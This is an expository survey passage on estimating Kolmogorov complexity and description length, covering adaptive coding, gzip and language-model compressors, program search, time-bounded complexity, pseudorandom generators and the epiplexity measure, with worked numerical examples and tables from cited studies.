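Take a string of 1,000 binary symbols, of which 900 are ones. With no model, each symbol costs one bit and the total is 1,000. A predictor that knows the frequency in advance gives each one a probability of 0.9, so a one costs 0.152 bits and a zero costs 3.32. The total is

900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.32 ≈ 469 bits.

A predictor that doesn't know the frequency can learn it as it goes. The Krichevsky-Trofimov rule, named after two information theorists, starts each count at one half. After a ones and b zeros, the probability that the next symbol is a one is

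(a + ½) / (a + b + 1).

The first symbol has a probability of ½ and costs one bit. If it is a one, the probability of another one rises to 0.75, at a cost of 0.42 bits. By the end of the string, the rule gives a one a probability of about 0.8996. The product of all 1,000 probabilities is

Γ(a + ½) Γ(b + ½) / (π (a + b)!),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For a = 900 and b = 100 this comes to about 474.3 bits. Learning the frequency has cost 5.3 bits more than knowing it.

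A general formula gives nearly the same figure. For models with k adjustable numbers and N independent observations, *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* gives the extra length of a good two-part code as roughly (k/2) log N, under standard statistical assumptions. With k = 1 and N = 1,000, that is five bits. The formula does not carry over to neural networks, which usually meet none of these assumptions, as Blier and Ollivier note. For a network with a million weights and 60,000 training examples, it would give about 8 million bits.

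The table compares these codes with two-part codes and with a predictor that has memorised the string. All the figures leave out the fixed decoding program.

| Code | Bits for the predictor | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Frequency known in advance | not counted | 469 | 469 |
| Two-part, frequency sent as a 32-bit number | 32 | 469 | 501 |
| Two-part, frequency sent to the nearest 1/32 | 5 | 469 | 474 |
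| Krichevsky-Trofimov rule | included in the data | 474 | 474 |
| Memorised string, predictor ignored | not counted | 0 | 0 |
| Memorised string, predictor included | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Rounding the frequency to the nearest 1/32 changes it from 0.9 to 29/32, which makes the encoded data only a third of a bit longer. Sending the frequency with 32 bits would take 27 more bits and remove only that third of a bit.

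There are about 2^464 ways to arrange 900 ones and 100 zeros, so by the counting argument nearly all of them need about 464 bits or more. For those strings, 474 bits is close to the best possible. But the rule gives every arrangement the same code length, because its total depends only on the counts. A string of 900 ones followed by 100 zeros also gets a code length of 474 bits, although a few instructions and two small numbers would describe it.

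### Squared error as a code length

Many predictors output a single value, and their designers measure error as the squared difference between that value and the observation. To turn this error into a code length, we need a probability for each possible observation. The usual choice is a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on the prediction, with a width s equal to the assumed noise scale.

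The bell curve gives a density, which is a probability per unit of length. An actual instrument records values to some finite precision d, and if d is small compared with s, the probability of a recorded value is about d times the density. Taking minus the logarithm gives, for an error of r,

bits = log(s√(2π) / d) + r² / (2s² ln 2).

The first term is the same for every observation as long as s and d stay fixed, and the second is proportional to the squared error.

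Suppose a thermometer reads to a tenth of a degree and a prediction is off by two degrees. With a noise scale of two degrees, the squared-error term is 0.72 bits and the constant term is 5.65 bits, so the observation takes 6.4 bits to encode. Halving the scale to one degree multiplies the squared-error term by four, to 2.89 bits, and lowers the constant term by one bit, for a total of 7.5 bits. Doubling the original scale to four degrees gives 6.8 bits. A thermometer that reads to a hundredth of a degree would add 3.3 bits in each case, even if the errors stayed the same.

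Leaving out the precision can give a negative code length, which is impossible. For example, the negative logarithm of the density is −5.3 for a perfect prediction with a scale of 0.01.

The scale that minimises the total is the root of the mean squared error. If M is the mean squared error and s² is set equal to it, the average cost per observation becomes

½ log(2πe M / d²), with e ≈ 2.718.

The code length depends on the logarithm of M, so halving the mean squared error saves half a bit per observation, whether the error falls from 100 to 50 or from 0.01 to 0.005. In raw squared error, the first improvement is 10,000 times larger than the second. Someone who picks the scale after seeing the data also has to count the bits needed to send the scale, or learn it prequentially, like the frequency in the worked example.

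### What raw squared error leaves out

Raw squared error doesn't specify s or d, so an agent that uses it as a score has no value in bits. We can't compare the score with the number of bits needed to send the data without a model, or check whether a more complicated predictor saves enough bits to make up for its longer description. If the agent maximises task reward minus β times the squared error, β equals the penalty per bit multiplied by 1/(2s² ln 2), which is unknown because s hasn't been chosen.

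If two predictors are tested on the same observations with the same fixed scale and precision, the one with the smaller summed squared error also gives the shorter code for the data. The ranking can change if the scale is fitted separately for different parts of the data, or if the predictors have descriptions of different lengths.

Unlike code lengths, squared errors can't be compared across different kinds of observation. Changing a distance sensor from metres to millimetres multiplies its squared errors by a million, but the code length stays the same because s and d change by the same factor as the errors. Adding squared errors from several sensors amounts to assuming the same noise scale for all of them, so the sensor with the numerically largest errors dominates the score.

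A single predicted value also cannot represent several possible outcomes. Suppose an observation is either −1 or +1 with equal probability, recorded to a precision of 0.01. The prediction that minimises the expected squared error is 0, a value that never occurs, and the error is 1 every time. With the best scale, s = 1, the Gaussian code uses 8.7 bits per observation. A predictor that gave each of the two values a probability of ½ would need one bit. Squared temporal difference (TD) errors are even harder to interpret as code lengths, because they compare a prediction of a discounted future sum with a target that includes the following prediction as well as the next observation.

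Some agents first pass each observation through a neural network that turns it into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and then measure errors in predicting those features. A noise scale and a precision turn these errors into a code length, but only for the features. To recover the observation, a receiver would also need the bits for everything the features leave out, so the code length is no longer an upper bound on the observation's complexity. In the extreme case, a network that gives every observation the same features makes the prediction error zero, even if the observations are coin flips.

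If the features are learned, their scale can drift during training. Halving the value of every feature cuts the squared error to a quarter, although the predictor has learned nothing new. The same squared error may therefore correspond to very different numbers of bits early and late in training.

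## Which estimators are in use, and how large are their errors?

No algorithm can compute a useful lower bound on K(x), so we can't measure exactly how far a code length exceeds K(x). We can only show that the excess is at least a certain size, by finding a shorter description of the same data. If one compressor reduces a file to 100 kilobytes and another reduces it to 60, the first code length exceeds K(x) by at least 40 kilobytes, ignoring the sizes of the two decompressors. The best test data come from a known short generator, because the generator is itself a short description of the data.

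The program known to have generated a sequence may not be the shortest one that prints it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) defines a class of 177,591 small programs that print sequences of the symbols 0, 1 and 2, and gives each program a length in bits. One of them computes each symbol from the previous two, is 20.43 bits long, and prints 011011011…. A program that repeats the block 011 prints the same sequence and is only about 8 bits long, measured the same way. The errors below are therefore lower bounds.

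### Dictionary compressors

The compression program gzip replaces each repeated passage with a pointer that gives the distance back to the earlier passage and its length. It then assigns shorter codewords to more frequent symbols and pointers. A pointer can reach back only 32 kilobytes.

Suppose a file consists of 40 kilobytes of random bytes followed by an exact copy of them. The matching bytes are 40 kilobytes back, too far for gzip to find, so its output is about 80 kilobytes long. A program that stores the block once and prints it twice takes about 40 kilobytes, so gzip's slack is at least 320,000 bits. If the block is only 30 kilobytes long, gzip finds the whole copy and its output is close to 30 kilobytes.

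The same limit affects compression distance, the practical version of the normalised information distance. Let C be the compressed length and xy the file x followed by the file y. The distance is

[C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}] / max{C(x), C(y)}.

The distance is close to 0 for the 30-kilobyte block and its copy, as it should be. For the 40-kilobyte block and its copy, it is (80 − 40)/40 = 1, the same as for two files with nothing in common. Clustering long files with gzip may therefore sort them partly by length.

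gzip also misses any pattern that is not an exact repetition. In the sequence 110, 113, 116, 119, no passage occurs twice, so there is nothing for a pointer to refer to. And it needs a fairly long input before it saves much. Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The KoLMogorov Test*, measured its compression rate, the compressed size divided by the original size, on 8-bit speech recordings. The rate was 0.97 for samples of 16 bytes, 0.62 for 128 bytes and 0.40 for a whole megabyte. An agent that scores its last 128 actions with gzip would be measuring the compressor's start-up cost along with its own behaviour.

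Yoran and colleagues report that gzip compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia text to 0.32 of its original size. The best result in the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress that text, is about 0.11. Gzip therefore overestimates the text's Kolmogorov complexity by at least 210 megabytes, nearly two thirds of gzip's output.

### Neural predictors

Delétang and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model combined with arithmetic coding could compress both audio and text. Yoran and colleagues cite that study's compression rates (compressed size divided by original size) for a gigabyte of audio, which are 0.249 for a model with a billion weights and 0.364 for gzip. At two bytes per weight, including the model adds two gigabytes and raises its rate to about 2.25.

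Yoran and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on one megabyte of each kind of data. The synthetic data come from small random programs, so their generators are known. The table leaves out the size of the model.

| Data | gzip, 128-byte samples | gzip, whole megabyte | Language model, 128-byte samples | Language model, 1,024-byte samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
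| Text | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| 8-bit audio | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 16-bit audio | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| DNA | 1.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Synthetic | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

On samples of the same length, the language model always compresses best. gzip does better than the model on text when it can compress the whole megabyte at once. Yoran and colleagues attribute the model's weak result on text to the fact that they gave it the characters as decimal numbers. Including the weights would add about 3,000 to every rate in the last two columns, because the model takes up three gigabytes and the data one megabyte.

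*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the language model as part of the reference machine, so the model's size becomes part of the additive constant. Two texts can then be compared if the same model scores both, but on a machine without the model, that constant is billions of bits.

A language model can detect a pattern but miss part of it. Yoran and colleagues give the example of a sequence of 74 numbers, each stored in one byte, that includes a run going up in threes from 110 to 173. Given the run up to 170, the model assigns 173 a probability of only a quarter, so encoding it takes two bits. The next run starts at 156, and encoding that jump takes 11 bits. The whole sequence takes 592 bits uncompressed, more than 592 with gzip, and 416 with the language model. A six-line program that prints the sequence takes 320 bits, 181 of them for a list of numbers with no obvious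 pattern.

### Neural networks trained to have short descriptions

An alternative is to include the length of the network's description in the training objective. Shaw and colleagues, whose universal two-part codes appeared earlier, prove how well such an objective could do for a transformer. They consider the smallest total of program length plus bits for the data that any program can achieve within a limit R on running time and memory. A family of codes, one for each R, is asymptotically optimal if each code's minimum total exceeds this smallest total by at most a constant. As R increases, the code's minimum then approaches the minimum total under exact K, up to a constant.

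To show that such codes exist, they use a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights. Most of the weights form a fixed interpreter that simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. A series of vectors placed before the input stores the simulated program. Describing the network therefore takes as many bits as the program does, plus a constant for the interpreter. More layers allow more computing steps, and more vectors allow more memory.

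That code is tied to one simulated machine and is hard to train on. Shaw and colleagues therefore prove the same property for an objective that ordinary gradient training can use. This objective replaces each weight with a probability distribution and measures, in bits, how far that distribution is from a prior shared by a group of weights. The prior is a mixture of several bell curves, so weights that cluster around a few values take few bits to describe.

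The theorem applies to the minimum of the objective, which training may not reach. Shaw and colleagues tested this on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. All the networks below fitted the training data perfectly. The last column gives their accuracy on a test that required generalising to other lengths.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the network | Accuracy on the length test |
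|---|---|---|---|
| Random | log loss only | not counted | 56.4% |
| Random | description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | description length | 870 | 100% |

The trained network's description is more than 3,000 times as long as the hand-built network's, though both perform the task perfectly on the training data. An agent that used the trained network's figure to estimate complexity would overestimate it by at least 2.8 million bits. Better training might remove much of this error, since the hand-built solution scores much better on the objective. In a simpler experiment with a two-layer network, Shaw and colleagues found that the prior had collapsed to a single peak during training, so it could no longer give short descriptions to weights that cluster around several separate values. They suspect this is one cause of the failure.

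Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, had more success with a looser objective. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Liao and Gu look for the shortest program that prints the complete puzzle, with any answer filled in. They assume that this program will tend to print the right answer, because a wrong one would break the pattern and need extra bits.

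The program they imagine feeds random numbers into a small neural network, which outputs probabilities for the colour of each cell. The training loss has two parts:

- the bits needed to steer the random numbers towards useful values
- the bits needed to correct the output so that it matches the known grids

A new network with 76,000 weights trains only on the puzzle it has to solve, for 2,000 steps, which takes about 20 minutes. With two guesses per puzzle, the method solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles. A standard image network trained under the same restriction solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. OpenAI's o3, which had trained on text from across the internet, reached 87.5% in 2024 on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

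In one puzzle, the solver must colour boxes according to which side of the grid they are on. After training, four of the 18 parts of the network's input contained nearly all of its information. These four parts encoded the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is roughly how a person would describe the rule.

The loss is not an upper bound on K, however, because it leaves out the network's weights. At 16 bits each, these would take 1.2 million bits per puzzle, while a grid of 30 by 30 cells in ten colours takes only about 3,000 bits without a model. Liao and Gu also count the correction term more heavily, and they never produce the compressed program, because steering the random numbers exactly would take exponential time. It is also unclear how much of the score is due to the objective, because they designed the network for these puzzles. It works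 the same way when a grid is rotated or its colours are exchanged, and the image network they compare it with has no such design.

### Searching for a program

A more direct approach is to look for a short program that prints the data. The program's length gives a valid upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, and the bound doesn't have to include the size of a large model because decoding needs only the program and an interpreter. In the KoLMogorov Test, Yoran and colleagues gave language models sequences of up to 128 bytes and asked for the shortest Python program that would print each one. A program that just lists the data counts as correct.

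GPT-4o wrote a correct program for 54% of the text samples, 50% of the DNA samples and 45% of the synthetic ones. Llama-3.1-405B did so for 6.5%, 25% and 33%. Even after compression with gzip, the correct programs were on average longer than the gzipped data, by 94% for GPT-4o on text. Yoran and colleagues read a sample of the correct programs for natural data and found that more than 95% repeated the input in some form. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference. All these models date from 2024, so the scores don't show what current models could do.

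Yoran and colleagues then trained their own models on a million programs in a small language for building sequences, each paired with its output. The larger model, with eight billion weights, found a correct program for 92.5% of new synthetic sequences, with a compression rate of 0.38. The sequences average about 76 bytes, or 607 bits. At the measured rates, they compress to about 231 bits as programs, 273 with the language model and arithmetic coding, and 573 with gzip on short samples. On these data, gzip's slack is therefore at least 340 bits per sequence, and the language model's is at least 40, even without counting the language model's weights.

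This success depended on the test data matching the training data. On natural data, the same trained models were right at most 0.1% of the time. The success also depended on how the programs were encoded. Programs from the smaller trained model beat gzip and the language model under a code designed for the small language, but saved as plain text they were 5.26 times as long as the data they printed.

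Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, used program search without learning. The search spends up to ten minutes per sequence trying programs for a simple machine with up to eight memory registers. It counts a program as found only if the program is shorter than the data and a weighted vote among the programs that fit the data, with shorter programs weighted more, correctly predicts a continuation withheld from the search. To check for false discoveries, Silva shuffled the terms of 201 irregular sequences, and the search found no program for any of them.

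Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each on or off, in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The centre cell's states form a chaotic sequence. Sending the first 500 takes 500 bits without a model, but the engine found a 74.5-bit program that generates them. An estimator that gives 500 bits for this sequence therefore overestimates its complexity by at least 425 bits, apart from the constant for the interpreter. Rule 30 was one of 14 sequences that Silva used while developing the engine, so this is not a test on new data.

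Overall, the engine found programs for 2,383 of 3,914 sequences, or 61%. But many of those sequences are identical, because a cellular automaton and its mirror image produce the same centre column. Counting each sequence once, the engine succeeded on 606 of 2,095, or 29%. Every automaton sequence has a short program, since a few bits specify the rule and a fixed simulator generates the sequence. So when the engine failed on one of these, its estimate was too high.

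A blind search through all programs of up to 74 bits would have to try more than 10^22 of them. Many search methods try to do better by scoring each candidate on how much of the data it reproduces, and then improving the best ones. Silva proves a limit on all methods that use only such scores. Suppose the score stays flat until κ choices in the program are all changed together, and each choice has d options. In the worst case, the number of candidates to score before finding an improvement is then at least proportional to

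(d − 1)^κ / m,

where m is the number of combinations that improve the score. With eight registers to choose from, ten linked choices and one right combination, this is 7^10, or about 280 million.

The engine avoids the limit for some programs by inferring parts of their structure from the data, but Silva proves that this method misses almost all the sequences that certain kinds of program can produce. Under further conditions, halving the number of candidates in a search takes at least one bit of built-in structural knowledge. The timings are consistent with search needing a lot of computation, since the engine either found a program within ten minutes or, with six exceptions, ran until time was up. Silva notes that the engine's schedule also affects these times, which makes them weak evidence for the theorem.

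### Counting the outputs of small machines

Compressors do badly on strings of a few dozen bits, where their fixed costs are larger than any saving. Hector Zenil and colleagues developed a method for such strings, based on a result called the coding theorem. Imagine feeding coin flips to a universal machine as its program. A particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l), so a string with a short program is a likely output. If m(x) is the total probability of all programs that print x, the theorem states that

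K(x) = −log m(x) + a constant.

The method estimates m(x) by running many small Turing machines on an empty input and counting how often each string appears as output. If one in every 1,000 halting machines outputs a string, its estimated complexity is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The halting problem is manageable here because mathematicians have worked out the longest that any Turing machine with fewer than five states can run before it halts. Any machine still running after that will never halt.

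Vitányi objects that the method ignores the constant in the theorem. The proof uses a machine that decodes a complicated code, and the constant includes the length of that machine's description, which he estimates at much more than 100 bits. The complexities measured in the experiments are below about 20 bits. The theorem therefore allows errors several times larger than the measured values, and Vitányi concludes that the approach is only suggestive and that nobody can prove it correct as it stands.

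He also objects to the formula behind the method. As he reads it, machine number i gets a weight of 1/i, so the weights have an infinite sum (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), whereas probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. This objection is easier to answer than the first, because frequencies counted over a finite set of machines always add up to 1.

The constant in the proof is only an upper limit on the method's error, so the actual error could be much smaller. If very different kinds of small machine ranked short strings in the same order, that would support the method's ranking but not its values in bits, which for short strings depend on the choice of universal machine. The counts are better understood as a measure of how easily certain small machines produce a string.

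For longer strings, Zenil and colleagues combine estimates from precomputed libraries. Silva points out that this does not recover a single program that generates the whole string. The method therefore has no direct way to detect that one short program can generate a million digits of pi.

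## Which regularities does a limited predictor miss, and can it tell structure from noise?

Compressors such as gzip fail on the digits of pi, but anyone who suspects that a file contains pi can check in seconds. With an encrypted file, the encryption method may be public and only a few thousand bits long, yet nobody without the key knows how to predict the next bit better than chance. A predictor with limited computing time has to encode such data as if they were noise. Its loss also depends on the order in which the data arrive, which hardly affects Kolmogorov complexity. Even a perfect estimate of Kolmogorov complexity would not show how much of the data is structure and how much is noise.

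### Programs that take too long to run

Time-bounded complexity counts only programs that finish within a stated number of steps. For a string x of n bits and a time limit t,

K^t(x) = min { length(q) : U(q) outputs x within t(n) steps }.

Unlike K(x), K^t(x) is computable, because a search can stop each candidate program after t(n) steps. But there are about 2^n candidates, so the search is impractical for long strings. K^t(x) is never below K(x), and it falls towards K(x) as the time limit rises. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe this as a curve that starts at about n bits, because the fastest program contains the string and prints it. Charles Bennett calls a string "logically deep" if its curve is still falling at very long running times.

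Perfect chess play probably has a regularity that a limited predictor would miss. A short program containing the rules of chess could in principle list the best moves in a million given positions by searching every continuation to the end of the game. Finzi and colleagues estimate that the rules take a few hundred bytes. No computer could finish the search, so a practical predictor has to learn what good moves look like. The networks that do this in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, have tens of millions of parameters.

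### Programs that are too hard to find

A block cipher scrambles a block of data using a secret key. Encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the same key and joining the results gives a stream that looks random. The software library JAX generates random numbers this way.

Suppose such a stream is a billion bits long and was made with a 256-bit key chosen by coin flips. A program that contains the key, the cipher and the length of the stream can print all of it. If the cipher takes 10,000 bits to describe, K is at most about 10,300 bits. The program is also fast, so K^t is just as small for any reasonable time limit. But the program is hard to find, because there are about 10^77 possible keys and, for a good cipher, nobody knows a method much better than trying them one by one. A predictor without the key therefore needs about a billion bits to encode the stream, nearly 100,000 times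 this bound on K.

Cryptographers call a function that produces such streams a pseudorandom generator. It stretches a seed of k random bits into n bits that no efficient test can tell from n coin flips. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of k. Such a test's probability of accepting the generator's output may differ from its probability of accepting coin flips by at most ε(k), which must shrink faster than 1/k, 1/k², and every other inverse power of k.

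Finzi and colleagues prove that any efficient predictor has an average log loss of at least

n − 2 − nε(k)

on the output of a pseudorandom generator with a random seed. If ε were one in a trillion, the loss on a billion bits would be within about two bits of a billion. The proof turns a good predictor into a test. Probabilities add up to 1, so a predictor can shorten fewer than one in a million of all strings by 20 bits or more. If it shortened the generator's output by 20 bits noticeably more often than that, then checking for a 20-bit saving would distinguish the output from coin flips. Adding up the same limit for savings of every size gives the bound.

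The theorem assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which no one has proved. It also describes what happens as seeds get longer, so it doesn't prove anything about a particular cipher with a 256-bit key. People trust such ciphers because years of attacks have failed to break them.

### Why predicting the next bit is enough

Log loss measures only how well the earlier bits predict the next one. But Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that if no efficient predictor does noticeably better than guessing on any next bit, no efficient test can distinguish the stream from coin flips, even a test that examines the whole string.

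The converse is easy because a successful predictor is itself a test. For Yao's direction, suppose a test accepts 60% of a generator's 1,000-bit outputs but only 50% of coin-flip strings. Mixed strings take their first i bits from the generator and the rest from coin flips. As i goes from 0 to 1,000, the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60%, so at some step it must rise by at least 0.01 percentage points. That step changes only one bit, replacing a coin flip with the generator's bit.

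A predictor for that bit can therefore take the genuine bits before it, guess the bit at random, fill the rest of the string with coin flips, and run the test. If the test accepts, the predictor keeps its guess; otherwise it reverses the guess. Its prediction is right at least 50.01% of the time.

An advantage this small would be hard to see in a loss curve. A predictor that is right with probability ½ + δ saves about 2.9δ² bits, which here is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ bits. Yao's theorem guarantees that a detectable flaw can be predicted, but the flaw may therefore not be visible in a trained predictor's loss.

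### Cryptography and time-bounded complexity

Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs. In 2020, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when time-bounded complexity, K^t(x), is hard to compute on average. Here t(n) can be any polynomial time limit at least slightly larger than n, and "hard on average" means that, for some fixed polynomial p, every efficient randomised algorithm gets K^t(x) wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings.

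One half of the proof uses an easily computed function that takes a program of ℓ bits, runs it for t(n) steps, and returns ℓ and the program's output. If some algorithm could usually invert this function, we could use it to search for a one-bit program that prints a given string x, then a two-bit program, and so on. The length of the first program found would be K^t(x). So if no one-way function exists, K^t is easy to compute on nearly all strings. The other half is harder because an ordinary pseudorandom generator's outputs are such a small share of all strings that an algorithm could get every one of them wrong and still have a high average success rate. Liu and Pass had to build a generator whose outputs are less rare.

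An efficient algorithm that computed K^t correctly on nearly every string would therefore break modern cryptography. However, the theorem concerns exact values. As the counting argument showed, a string's length is within a few bits of its K^t for most strings.

### The order of the data

Under K, describing x and then y takes the same number of bits as describing y and then x, up to a logarithmic term. For a limited predictor, the two totals can differ. Suppose a file contains two large prime numbers and their product. If the primes come first, the predictor can multiply them, so the product needs no extra bits. If the product comes first, the primes require extra bits because no known efficient method can find them, even though the product determines them.

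Finzi and colleagues prove a general version using a one-way permutation, a function f that rearranges the n-bit strings and is hard to reverse. Let x be n coin flips and y = f(x). Each takes about n bits to encode on its own, and y takes almost none once x is known. If a predictor gave the right x a high probability after seeing y, sampling from it would reverse f. A limited predictor's log loss on x therefore exceeds any fixed multiple of log n once n is large enough. This guarantee is weak, since log n is only 20 when n is a million. If the best efficient method reversed f with probability 2^(−n/2), the loss would be at least n/2 bits.

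This affects objectives such as Lewandowski and colleagues' interactivity, which measures how much an agent's past behaviour helps to describe its future. Suppose the past is f(x), the future is x, and both are 1,000 bits long. With unlimited time, a program can recover x from f(x) by trying every possible x, so the two share about 1,000 bits. If an efficient predictor can recover almost nothing about x from f(x), its estimate of the shared information will be near zero. If x is the past and f(x) the future, the estimate rises to about 1,000 bits, although the exact value hardly changes.

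Finzi and colleagues looked for the effect in transformers trained on Rule 30, the cellular automaton with the chaotic centre column. Researchers believe Rule 30 is hard to run backwards. The network's loss reached the theoretical minimum when it predicted the state after eight steps from the starting state, but stayed above the minimum when it predicted the starting state from the later one.

They also trained networks of 1 million to 160 million parameters on games from the chess site Lichess, with each game written either as the moves followed by the final board or as the board followed by the moves. When the moves come first, the network can work out the board by tracking each move. Putting the board first requires the network to infer how the game could have led there, and the remaining loss was higher. The difference disappeared when the networks were trained with little compute, probably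 because they had learned only surface statistics that both versions share.

### Separating pattern from accident

A total description length adds the bits that describe a pattern to the bits that describe accidents, and so an agent rewarded for a high total may simply seek out noise. Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate them. Describe a string x by first describing a set A that contains it, and then saying which member of A it is. The set holds the pattern, and choosing a member takes log |A| bits. His structure function gives the smallest possible second part for each limit i on the first:

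h(i) = min { log |A| : A contains x and K(A) ≤ i }.

A typical 1,000-bit string with 900 ones can be described by specifying a set that contains it and then picking it out of that set. The set of all 1,000-bit strings is very simple, but picking out the string then takes 1,000 bits. About ten more bits specify that there are 900 ones, which reduces the choice to 464 bits. After that, each further bit used to describe the set shortens the choice by only about one bit, so those bits describe accidental details of this particular string.

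The sophistication of x is the complexity of the simplest set A in which x is typical, meaning that no description of x given A is much shorter than log |A|. For the string above, it is a few dozen bits plus the length of a small program. It is also low for coin flips, where A is the set of all strings of that length, and for the digits of pi, where A can contain only that string of digits because a short program generates it.

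Strings of high sophistication exist, but no one can identify one. A highly sophisticated string must also be highly complex, so the limit on proving lower bounds for K also applies to sophistication. Finzi and colleagues put that limit at no more than a few thousand bits for typical machines.

Sophistication also assumes unlimited computing time, so the cipher stream counts as simple. Replacing K with K^t in the definition does not help, because every string then has a sophistication of no more than a constant. Sophistication requires the program that represents the pattern to halt on every input, which prevents a universal interpreter from serving as the pattern for every string. With a time limit, an interpreter with a built-in timeout meets this requirement and can serve as the pattern for any string, with everything specific to the string in the second part of the description.

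### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues avoid this collapse by measuring random sources of data instead of single strings. They allow any program P that can both generate n-bit strings and calculate their probabilities within T(n) steps. For a source X, let P* be the program that minimises

length(P) + average of log 1/P(X),

with ties going to the shortest program. The two parts of this minimum are the source's epiplexity and its time-bounded entropy:

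- epiplexity: S_T(X) = length(P*)
- time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = average of log 1/P*(X)

Epiplexity ("epistemic complexity") measures how much information the best model within the time limit contains, and time-bounded entropy measures how much information in the data that model cannot predict. The table gives rough values, worked out from the definitions, for sources of a million bits. "Small" means a short fixed program plus at most a few dozen bits.

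| Source | Typical K | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 repeated | small | small | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1,000,000 | small | 1,000,000 |
| Coin that lands heads 90% of the time | 469,000 | small | 469,000 |
| Cipher stream, key chosen at random | key plus cipher program | small | 1,000,000 |
| Cipher stream, one fixed key | key plus cipher program | key plus cipher program | 0 |

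The last row shows a weakness in the definition, which limits how long a program may run but not how long the search for it may take. If the key is fixed, the source has only one possible output, and the best program contains the key. A neural network trained on the same stream would learn nothing, so an estimate based on training would give almost no epiplexity and a million bits of entropy.

Little has been proved about sources with high epiplexity. If one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some sources grows at least in proportion to log n. This bound grows very slowly, and the proof does not construct an example. Evidence that real data contain large amounts of learnable structure has to come from measurements.

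### Two ways to estimate it

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search over neural networks of different sizes and training lengths. For each computing budget, they look for the network with the smallest total of model bits and data bits. The budget includes the time needed to repeat the training, because a receiver would reconstruct the network by repeating it.

The simpler estimate of the model bits is the regret of a prequential code, which is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the data are coin flips and each example is new, the loss never falls and the area is zero. If the data have a simple pattern, the loss drops quickly and the area is small. The area is large only if the loss falls substantially over a long stretch of training. Because memorised noise would also add to the area, Finzi and colleagues mostly train on each example once and measure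 the final loss on new data.

The area estimate subtracts one code length from another, and each may be too high, so the estimate doesn't bound the model's description length. The argument behind it also relies on the symmetry of K, so it doesn't guarantee that the short description runs in the allowed time.

The second estimate adds up the divergence between a teacher model and a student model over the whole of training:

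Σ KL(teacher ‖ student).

KL is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's samples with the student's probabilities. *Requential Coding* describes a code that sends each training sample in about KL bits, plus a small overhead. The sender and receiver hold identical copies of the student and use the same random seed to generate the same numbered list of samples from it. The sender chooses one so that the result is distributed like a sample from the teacher, then transmits its number. Both copies of the student train on that sample, and the receiver never needs the teacher. Finding the right sample could mean generating about 2^KL candidates, so in experiments the researchers sample directly from the teacher and only calculate how long the code would be.

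Suppose 90% of the symbols in the data are ones, and the student assigns a one a probability of 0.8. The area estimate counts 0.053 bits for the next symbol, the amount by which the student's expected loss exceeds the best possible loss. A teacher that predicts with the true frequency would give the same 0.053 bits. But a teacher that is still learning and only slightly ahead, at 0.82, gives less than 0.002 bits. The student needs more steps to reach 0.9 this way, but the total can be much smaller.

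This is why the area estimate is typically several times larger than the teacher-student one. Finzi and colleagues found that the two estimates mostly ranked datasets in a similar order, though they warn that this is not guaranteed. The teacher-student method took two to ten times as long to run.

Even the teacher-student code gives an upper bound only on the sum of epiplexity and entropy. A better model might have a longer or shorter description, so the estimate of epiplexity alone can be too low or too high.

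### Cellular automata and natural data

In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a cellular automaton, given the starting state. They measured the information in 100 million symbols of output for three rules. Given the input, the output of each rule can be described exactly in very few bits, because the description needs only the rule and the number of steps.

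| Rule | Behaviour | Estimated epiplexity | Estimated time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | low | low |
| 30 | chaotic | low | close to the maximum |
| 54 | complex moving patterns | high | medium |

For Rule 30, the loss never improved, so the networks found neither the rule nor any useful approximation to it. For Rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training. Finzi and colleagues attribute this to the networks learning about gliders, small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways.

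An experiment with Rule 54 showed that this structure depends on the computing budget. Some networks predicted the state after 64 steps directly, while others wrote out 16 states on the way, one every four steps. At low budgets the direct networks had the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Beyond a threshold, the step-by-step networks had the shorter one and epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because they had learned the simple rule. Writing out only two, four or eight states gave no advantage.

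A predictor may also need to learn more than is in the program that generated its data. Finzi and colleagues ran Rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. Hiding cells barely lengthens the generating program, but the network has to infer the missing values from the output it has seen so far. Estimated epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells, and the computing time needed for training grew exponentially. High epiplexity is therefore not evidence that the exact Kolmogorov complexity is high.

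The researchers compared five billion symbols each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, although images had the most information in total. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, mostly unpredictable details of individual pixels.

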